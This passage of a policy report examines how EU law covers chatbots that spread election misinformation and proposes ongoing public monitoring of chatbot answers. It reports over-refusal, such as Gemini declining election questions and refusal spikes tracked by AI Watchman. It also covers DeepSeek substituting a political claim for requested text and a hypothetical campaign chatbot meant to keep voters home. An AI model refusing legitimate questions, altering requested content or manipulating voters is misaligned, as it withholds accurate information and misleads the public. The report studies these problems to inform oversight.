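| ChatGPT finds the claim on a website and repeats it | From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce this kind of risk | OpenAI must consider false content, but can probably conclude that an accidental error is not a systemic risk |
| ChatGPT makes the same error without searching | The same duty may apply, if chat is a "related system" | The same |
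| A local newspaper's chatbot, built on another company's model, makes the error | No risk assessment, because the chatbot has too few users | The chatbot must identify itself as AI; the model's developer has the same duties as OpenAI above if its model is advanced enough |
| The voter reads the claim in a friend's post on a very large social network | The network must assess and reduce risks to elections | No duty for the friend |
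| A campaign builds a chatbot to keep opponents' supporters at home | No risk assessment by the campaign, unless its chatbot becomes very large | The ban on harmful manipulation may apply now, and the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 |

The newspaper's chatbot is the clearest example of a gap. The newspaper is too small for the DSA's risk duties, and the model's developer can argue that naming the wrong polling station isn't a risk specific to advanced capabilities. Suppose ten such chatbots use the same model and have 5 million users each. Together they could reach up to 50 million people, more than the DSA's threshold, but none of their operators would have to assess the risk to elections. The Code treats a model's total number of users as a source of risk, but under the Act's definition, the risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities.

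An accidental error is also unlikely to break the ban on manipulation, which covers techniques that the Act's recitals (the explanatory text at the start of the law) describe as impairing a person's "autonomy, decision-making or free choice". A chatbot that repeats a mistake from a web page isn't using a technique on anyone. The campaign's chatbot fits the ban much better, though someone would first have to find it and show who built it.

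Even when OpenAI clearly has a duty, one wrong answer does not break either law. The DSA requires the company to look for a pattern. Suppose that 2% of the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function each ask one question about voting before an election, and that 5% to 8% of the answers are wrong, roughly the error rate that Kevin Greene of Princeton found in the United States. ChatGPT would then give about 160,000 to 255,000 wrong answers. OpenAI could reduce that number by sending voters to official election sites and by testing answers in every EU language, since Greene found that accuracy varied between languages. The law does not specify how many wrong answers are acceptable.

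*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes three reporting channels that the Commission has opened under the AI Act. Members of the public can complain about suspected violations, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can report wrongdoing confidentially. The voter in this example could complain, but the AI Office would first have to decide that the error broke the Act, and the error probably didn't.

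### The quality of the assessments so far

The DSA has produced more evidence than the AI Act because its duties are older. The first large group of platforms and search engines published risk assessments in November 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office published a review of them. The review found that the companies paid much more attention to harmful content that users posted than to risks from their own design, such as the systems that choose what people see. It also found that the companies gave too little data to show whether their countermeasures worked, and too little evidence that they had consulted the people affected.

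These groups campaign for stronger regulation, so they had reason to be critical, but a reader can easily check their complaint about missing data. If a platform reports that it labels false election posts but doesn't report how many people saw those posts before and after it began labelling them, outsiders can't tell whether the labels reduced the risk. Missing data would be a bigger problem in an assessment of a chatbot, because outsiders can't see the conversations.

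In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading account verification, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern the quality of X's risk assessment, probably because it is much easier to prove that a company kept researchers out than that its analysis of public debate was too shallow. Penalizing X for obstructing researchers may still improve risk assessments if it persuades companies to let other people check them.

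Other cases have dealt directly with risks to elections. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over whether it had properly assessed and reduced such risks. Romania's constitutional court had just annulled the first round of a presidential election, amid allegations that a coordinated campaign on TikTok had promoted one candidate. The closest precedent for the imagined case came in May 2024, two years before ChatGPT's designation. The Commission used the DSA to order Microsoft to provide documents about the AI features in its search engine Bing, because it was concerned that false AI answers, deepfakes and other manipulation could mislead voters.

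None of these actions shows that the law has reduced how much misinformation people believe. To estimate the law's effect, researchers would need to know what companies would have done without it, and many companies already had teams working on election misinformation before the law applied. Researchers would do better to start by looking for specific changes that a company made because of an assessment, and testing those changes on users.

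### Objections to the two laws

Critics object that the harms are too vague to measure. A company can count wrong answers about polling stations, but there is no agreed way to measure a negative effect on public debate, and two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Defenders reply that a precise list would soon be out of date, because legislators could not have foreseen chatbots that search the web. ChatGPT's designation supports the defenders, since the DSA's broad wording allowed the Commission to cover a kind of product that hardly existed when the law was written. The Commission could leave the list of harms open and still require every company to report the same few figures on each election.

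Both laws also let companies assess themselves. A company chooses the questions, the methods and much of the data, and it has an interest in finding that its product is safe. The argument for self-assessment is that the company knows its product best, and that auditors, researchers and the regulator can check its work. This is reasonable if the checks are strong, but the company pays the DSA auditor. Without an agreed standard for a good assessment, an auditor can also do little more than confirm that the company followed its own method. The AI Act gives outside researchers no general right to data like the one in Article 40 of the DSA, so they depend more on what the company and the AI Office decide to publish.

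The third objection concerns free speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in July 2025 that the DSA pushes companies to suppress lawful political speech, even outside Europe. The Commission replies that the law does not define any new kind of illegal speech, and that Article 34 lists freedom of expression among the rights a company must protect. A platform that removes too much therefore also creates a risk that it has to assess. But companies have more reason to remove too much than too little, because a false claim that spreads before an election can lead to an investigation and bad publicity, while few people notice lawful posts that never appear. For chatbots, the easiest precaution is to refuse questions about elections, as Google's Gemini began to do in 2024, which prevents wrong answers about polling stations but also keeps users from getting correct information.

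Legislators can avoid much of this vagueness by covering only sudden disasters, as California did in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Companies and courts can apply these limits more easily than a test about harm to society as a whole. But the limits exclude a gradual loss of trust in elections or a decline in reliable news, however large, because neither is a single incident. They would probably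 also exclude the earlier example of a chatbot that persuades people to stop taking a medicine. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without studying how its model affects public knowledge.

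## Proposals for permanent public monitoring of chatbots

European regulators can demand a company's evidence about its chatbot, but they have little independent evidence to compare it with. Most outside researchers test chatbots once and publish the results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports one such test, which used election questions before the 2026 midterms. Its dataset, from the think tank ISD, contains 400 answers from each of six models and covers ten states.

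Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that such audits are useful but not enough. Danaé Metaxa is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Alex Engler directs a research centre on media and democracy. They propose longitudinal monitoring: asking the same systems the same questions at regular intervals and recording the answers. Researchers already study the labour market in a similar way, by surveying the same people for years.

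### Why a single audit is not enough

Metaxa and Engler describe chatbots as dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in other software and personalised.

A chatbot's answers can change from day to day, sometimes without any announcement. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot setups to score 40 decisions by US presidents, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Scores ran from −5 for the most harmful long-term effect to +5 for the most beneficial. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave a neutral score of zero to 8% or 14% of the decisions, depending on its setting, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. It then went back to normal. Vasilyev found no documented change that would explain the episode, and nothing in the interface would have alerted a user.

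A chatbot's old answers disappear unless someone saves them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two versions of xAI's Grok. In February 2026, the older version, Grok 3, took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so the comparison with its successor was possible only because the author had saved the conversations, and it cannot be extended to questions that Grok 3 was never asked.

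Companies also embed models in products that add search, filters and other sources of information. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. A researcher who tested the underlying model without this feature could have recorded errors that ChatGPT's users never saw. An audit from September also can't show what answers voters got from ChatGPT in November.

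Finally, chatbots personalise their answers using what they remember about a user, an effect that an auditor using a blank account would miss. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models questions about the midterms with identical search results but different stored notes about the user. When the note recorded a distrust of mainstream media, citations of sources presenting misinformation or conspiracy theories rose by 6.3 percentage points, with large differences between models.

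Regular testing works well for tracking answers that change or disappear, but it reveals little about the effects of embedding models in products or personalising their answers. Researchers could ask a model the same question every day and still miss the effect of a new data source or a stored note about a user. To detect these effects, they would have to test finished products with a range of invented users, and testing ten user profiles would take ten times as many questions as testing one.

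Daily testing may not always be the best use of money. In Vasilyev's results, the scores a chatbot gave 25 days apart usually differed less than the scores two companies' chatbots gave on the same day. The exception was Mistral's chatbot, which changed abruptly when the company merged two interfaces. For many purposes, testing another chatbot would be more informative than testing on another day, although a monthly test could easily have missed what happened to Opus 5.

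### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Metaxa helped to build. The team collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Their program tells each model to repeat each page, looks for standard refusal phrases, and publishes the refusal rates on a website. Wikipedia's neutral tone should give a model little reason to refuse, so a refusal suggests that the company behind the model restricts the subject. Metaxa and Engler describe the tests as weekly, but in 2025 the team tested language models every two weeks because a round took about ten days.

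Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1, but rates on some topics changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, while Texas legislators debated a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, then returned to normal a week later, according to Metaxa and Engler.

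These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic, so the increase for Israel was four pages at most. The increase for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The program also requested each page only once per round, so chance could have a large effect on the results. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some pages another 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. GPT-4.1 had probably become more restrictive about abortion, but a single request can easily give the wrong impression of how a model handles a page.

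Metaxa and Engler say that their data can't prove what caused either change. AI Watchman tracks so many refusal rates that coincidences are likely. It follows 52 groups of topics on five systems, counting OpenAI's separate content filter and DeepSeek's chatbot in two languages, which makes 260 rates. If each had a 1% chance of jumping by coincidence in any round, two or three would jump per round on average, and almost any social issue is in the news somewhere, so a chance jump could easily look like a response to events. A jump is a good reason for a journalist to question the company, but weak evidence that the company was responding to politics.

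AI Watchman's results are also only indirectly connected with misinformation, because a refusal leaves users uninformed but doesn't tell them anything false. When the researchers told DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". The published refusal rates leave out substitutions like this, because finding them reliably took too much manual work.

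### A four-month record of the 2024 election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat" at the start or a request for a short answer at the end. This produced more than 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

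Their design helps separate changes in a model from changes in the news. Campaign events should affect answers about who will win but not answers about how the election process works, so if the answers about the process change, the most likely cause is a change in the system. NewsGuard's audits lack this control because each round uses new claims. A permanent monitoring programme could use fixed questions to detect changes in the chatbots and new false claims to test how they handle current events.

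Models without internet access changed suddenly on three dates: 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October change had a known explanation, an update to GPT-4o by OpenAI. Many of the changes were trivial. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender, with a note that Kamala Harris was not currently the nominee. Afterwards it still declined, but with an apology first and a note that the nominations of Harris and Trump were not confirmed. Both answers were out of date. Cen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the answers, which are sensitive to wording as well as content, so a clear jump on their graphs might make no difference to a voter.

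The September 3 change affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two rivals are unlikely to alter their models on the same day, so the cause could be in the researchers' own system. They found such a problem elsewhere. To save money, they had cut off every answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and some strange patterns came from answers that stopped before reaching the point. A permanent programme will have to replace its own software from time to time, and it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that it doesn't mistake a change in its measurements for one in the chatbot.

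The study also tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT or other consumer products. Those products limited the number of questions and remembered past chats, so the study is an excellent record of how the models behaved but less certain evidence of what voters read.

### What people ask and what they believe

Recording chatbots' answers to set questions does not show what people ask them. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from Engler's centre, acknowledges that automated monitoring must mirror real conversations to produce meaningful results.

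In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified users' messages in 4.3 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them, and people mostly wanted practical help, such as information or a draft letter. After the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Trump, American users expressed more opinions and more extreme ones. A list of questions written in the summer might therefore match real use poorly just after an election. Zu did not study the chatbots' replies. The conversations came from people who used free research services or shared their chats publicly, and these people may not be typical users.

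Users could donate their conversations to researchers, who would see real questions and the answers people received, including any effect stored memories had on those answers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may leave out conversations that embarrass them, such as those in which they believed something absurd.

Companies could publish figures on what people ask chatbots without releasing any conversations. For example, a company could use software to label a random sample of conversations by subject, drop subjects that only a few people raised, and add a small random error to the remaining counts. Researchers could then weight each test question by how often people ask about its subject. Since the company would choose the labels, an outside auditor should check some of them against the original conversations.

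Linked surveys come closest to measuring belief. Participants share their conversations and regularly answer questions about what they know and think, much as in the eight-week persuasion experiment. But relevant conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues found that only 1,501 of the 202,521 conversations in those eight weeks (0.74%) concerned the midterms. If 5% to 8% of those midterm conversations had contained a wrong answer, roughly the error rate in Kevin Greene's test of voting questions, there would have been 75 to 120 such conversations among more than 3,000 people. That is probably too few to measure how the errors affected people's beliefs.

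A monitoring record would make a large enough survey much more useful, because without one researchers would not know which dates or chatbots to compare. Suppose the record shows that chatbot A began giving the wrong deadline for postal votes on 1 October, while chatbot B kept giving the right one. Over the next two weeks, the share of A's users who know the deadline falls from 70% to 62%, and the share of B's users falls from 71% to 69%. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the error lowered the share among A's users by about 6 percentage points.

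### The cost in money and privacy

Dai and colleagues estimated that testing DeepSeek and two OpenAI models every week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, with each question asked once. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, which would raise the fees to between about $170,000 and $360,000 a year. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 and used another $11,300 in free credits, a rate of about $145,000 a year. Staff, extra languages and invented users would add to these costs.

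Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly makes the results more reliable, but some error remains. If it gives a false answer 30% of the time, an estimate from 25 attempts will typically be off by about 9 points. Researchers could detect a large change in the answers to one question, but they would need to average results across many questions to detect a small change.

Studying people costs more than studying models. At the $4 a week that Velez and colleagues paid each participant, a panel of 3,000 people would cost up to $624,000 a year in payments alone.

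Collecting people's conversations with chatbots also creates a much greater privacy risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and relatives who never agreed to take part, and removing names does little to protect someone who describes an unusual job in a small town. A person suing a supplier of abortion pills could try to obtain conversations in which a woman in Texas had asked where to get them. Software on the participants' own devices could reduce the risk by labelling the conversations and sending researchers only the labels, but the researchers could not check the chatbots' answers for themselves.

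### Who chooses the questions and who pays

Whoever chooses the questions can influence the results without falsifying anything. AI Watchman took 401 of its 421 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other 20 from research on Chinese censorship. That makes sense for comparing American and Chinese models, but a British or Brazilian programme would need different topics. A government could deliberately skew the results by choosing questions that a disfavoured company's chatbot answers badly, or by treating its own disputed claims as correct.

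Independent researchers have political views too. Metaxa and Engler call a Trump administration order on the models the government buys "misguided and harmful". They also doubt that political neutrality is always good for the public, because they think misinformation is more common on the right. Even if they are correct, many conservatives would distrust a programme whose grading depended on people with these views.

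A monitoring programme could draw some of its test questions at random from those that people really ask, which would give it less choice over what to test. Reviewers with opposing politics could approve the remaining questions and the correct answers before testing begins. The programme should also keep some current questions secret from the companies and publish them later.

For funding, Metaxa and Engler want foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure and companies to offer cheaper access. They also want a future US administration to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and have it support monitoring. Any of these funders could withdraw after an unwelcome result. Company credits can also distort which models researchers test. OpenAI and Google gave Cen and colleagues credits but had no say over the research, while Anthropic and Perplexity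 gave none. A programme with little money might therefore test companies that give no credits less often.

A group of universities would probably run the programme best, with funding guaranteed for five or ten years and a board that no funder controls. Some of the money could come from a compulsory levy on large AI companies, which they could not withhold in response to criticism. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for researchers, because social media companies have used legal action to discourage such work. A right to see companies' internal data, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, would help researchers check whether their test questions resemble what real users ask.

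### When a finding should oblige somebody to act

Metaxa and Engler do not say when or how governments should regulate chatbots, so their proposal would produce evidence without requiring anyone to respond to it. This table gives examples of rules that could require a response.

| Finding | Who must act | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot often gives the wrong place or date for voting in the month before an election | The company | Correct the answers within two days and tell the election authority |
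| Refusals on a political subject jump, and repeated tests confirm it | The company | Explain publicly what it changed, if anything |
| Answers stay much less accurate in one official language than in another | The regulator | Order the company to reassess the risk |
| Users of several chatbots know less about basic public facts every year | The government | Pay for independent research into the cause |

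Each rule would need a number in place of words like "often", and a carelessly chosen number would cause many false alarms. Suppose a regulator accepts an error rate of 5% and requires action when a chatbot gets a question wrong at least 3 times out of 20. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 5% on every question would reach that limit by chance on about 15 of every 200 questions. Asking each of those questions another 100 times would quickly show that most were false alarms.

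Full Fact's 2026 report on the United Kingdom found that several public bodies share responsibility for dealing with false information, but none is in charge. It proposes an Information Resilience Unit, set up by law, to coordinate preparation for, and responses to, threats to public information. The unit would maintain a national plan for information incidents, with thresholds for action set in advance. Companies that run large platforms, search engines and AI systems would have to assess systemic risks, as some already do in the EU, and independent researchers would get better access to platform data.

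Full Fact supports its case with a YouGov poll from March 2026, in which 80% of UK adults said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of these, 27% said it had affected how likely they were to vote. People often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour, so the poll is better evidence of public worry than of harm. A monitoring programme would give the unit regular evidence about chatbots, and the unit could make sure somebody acted on it. But the programme and the unit should be separate, because a public body that both chose the questions and declared the incidents could more easily treat criticism of the government as misinformation.

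The newest international agreements deal with serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about such incidents. Britain wants its proposed Manchester Compact to cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). False information can already count as an incident in some records. *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, covers a study by the campaign group Ekō of four chatbots before Brazil's elections. An AI system wrote the explanation for including the entry, and the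 OECD doesn't present it as an official view. A slow decline in public knowledge would be much harder to report, because it has no date and no single company causes it. To count it as an incident, governments would have to agree beforehand on a measure, such as the share of adults who can answer a fixed set of questions about how to vote, and on how large a fall over several years would qualify.
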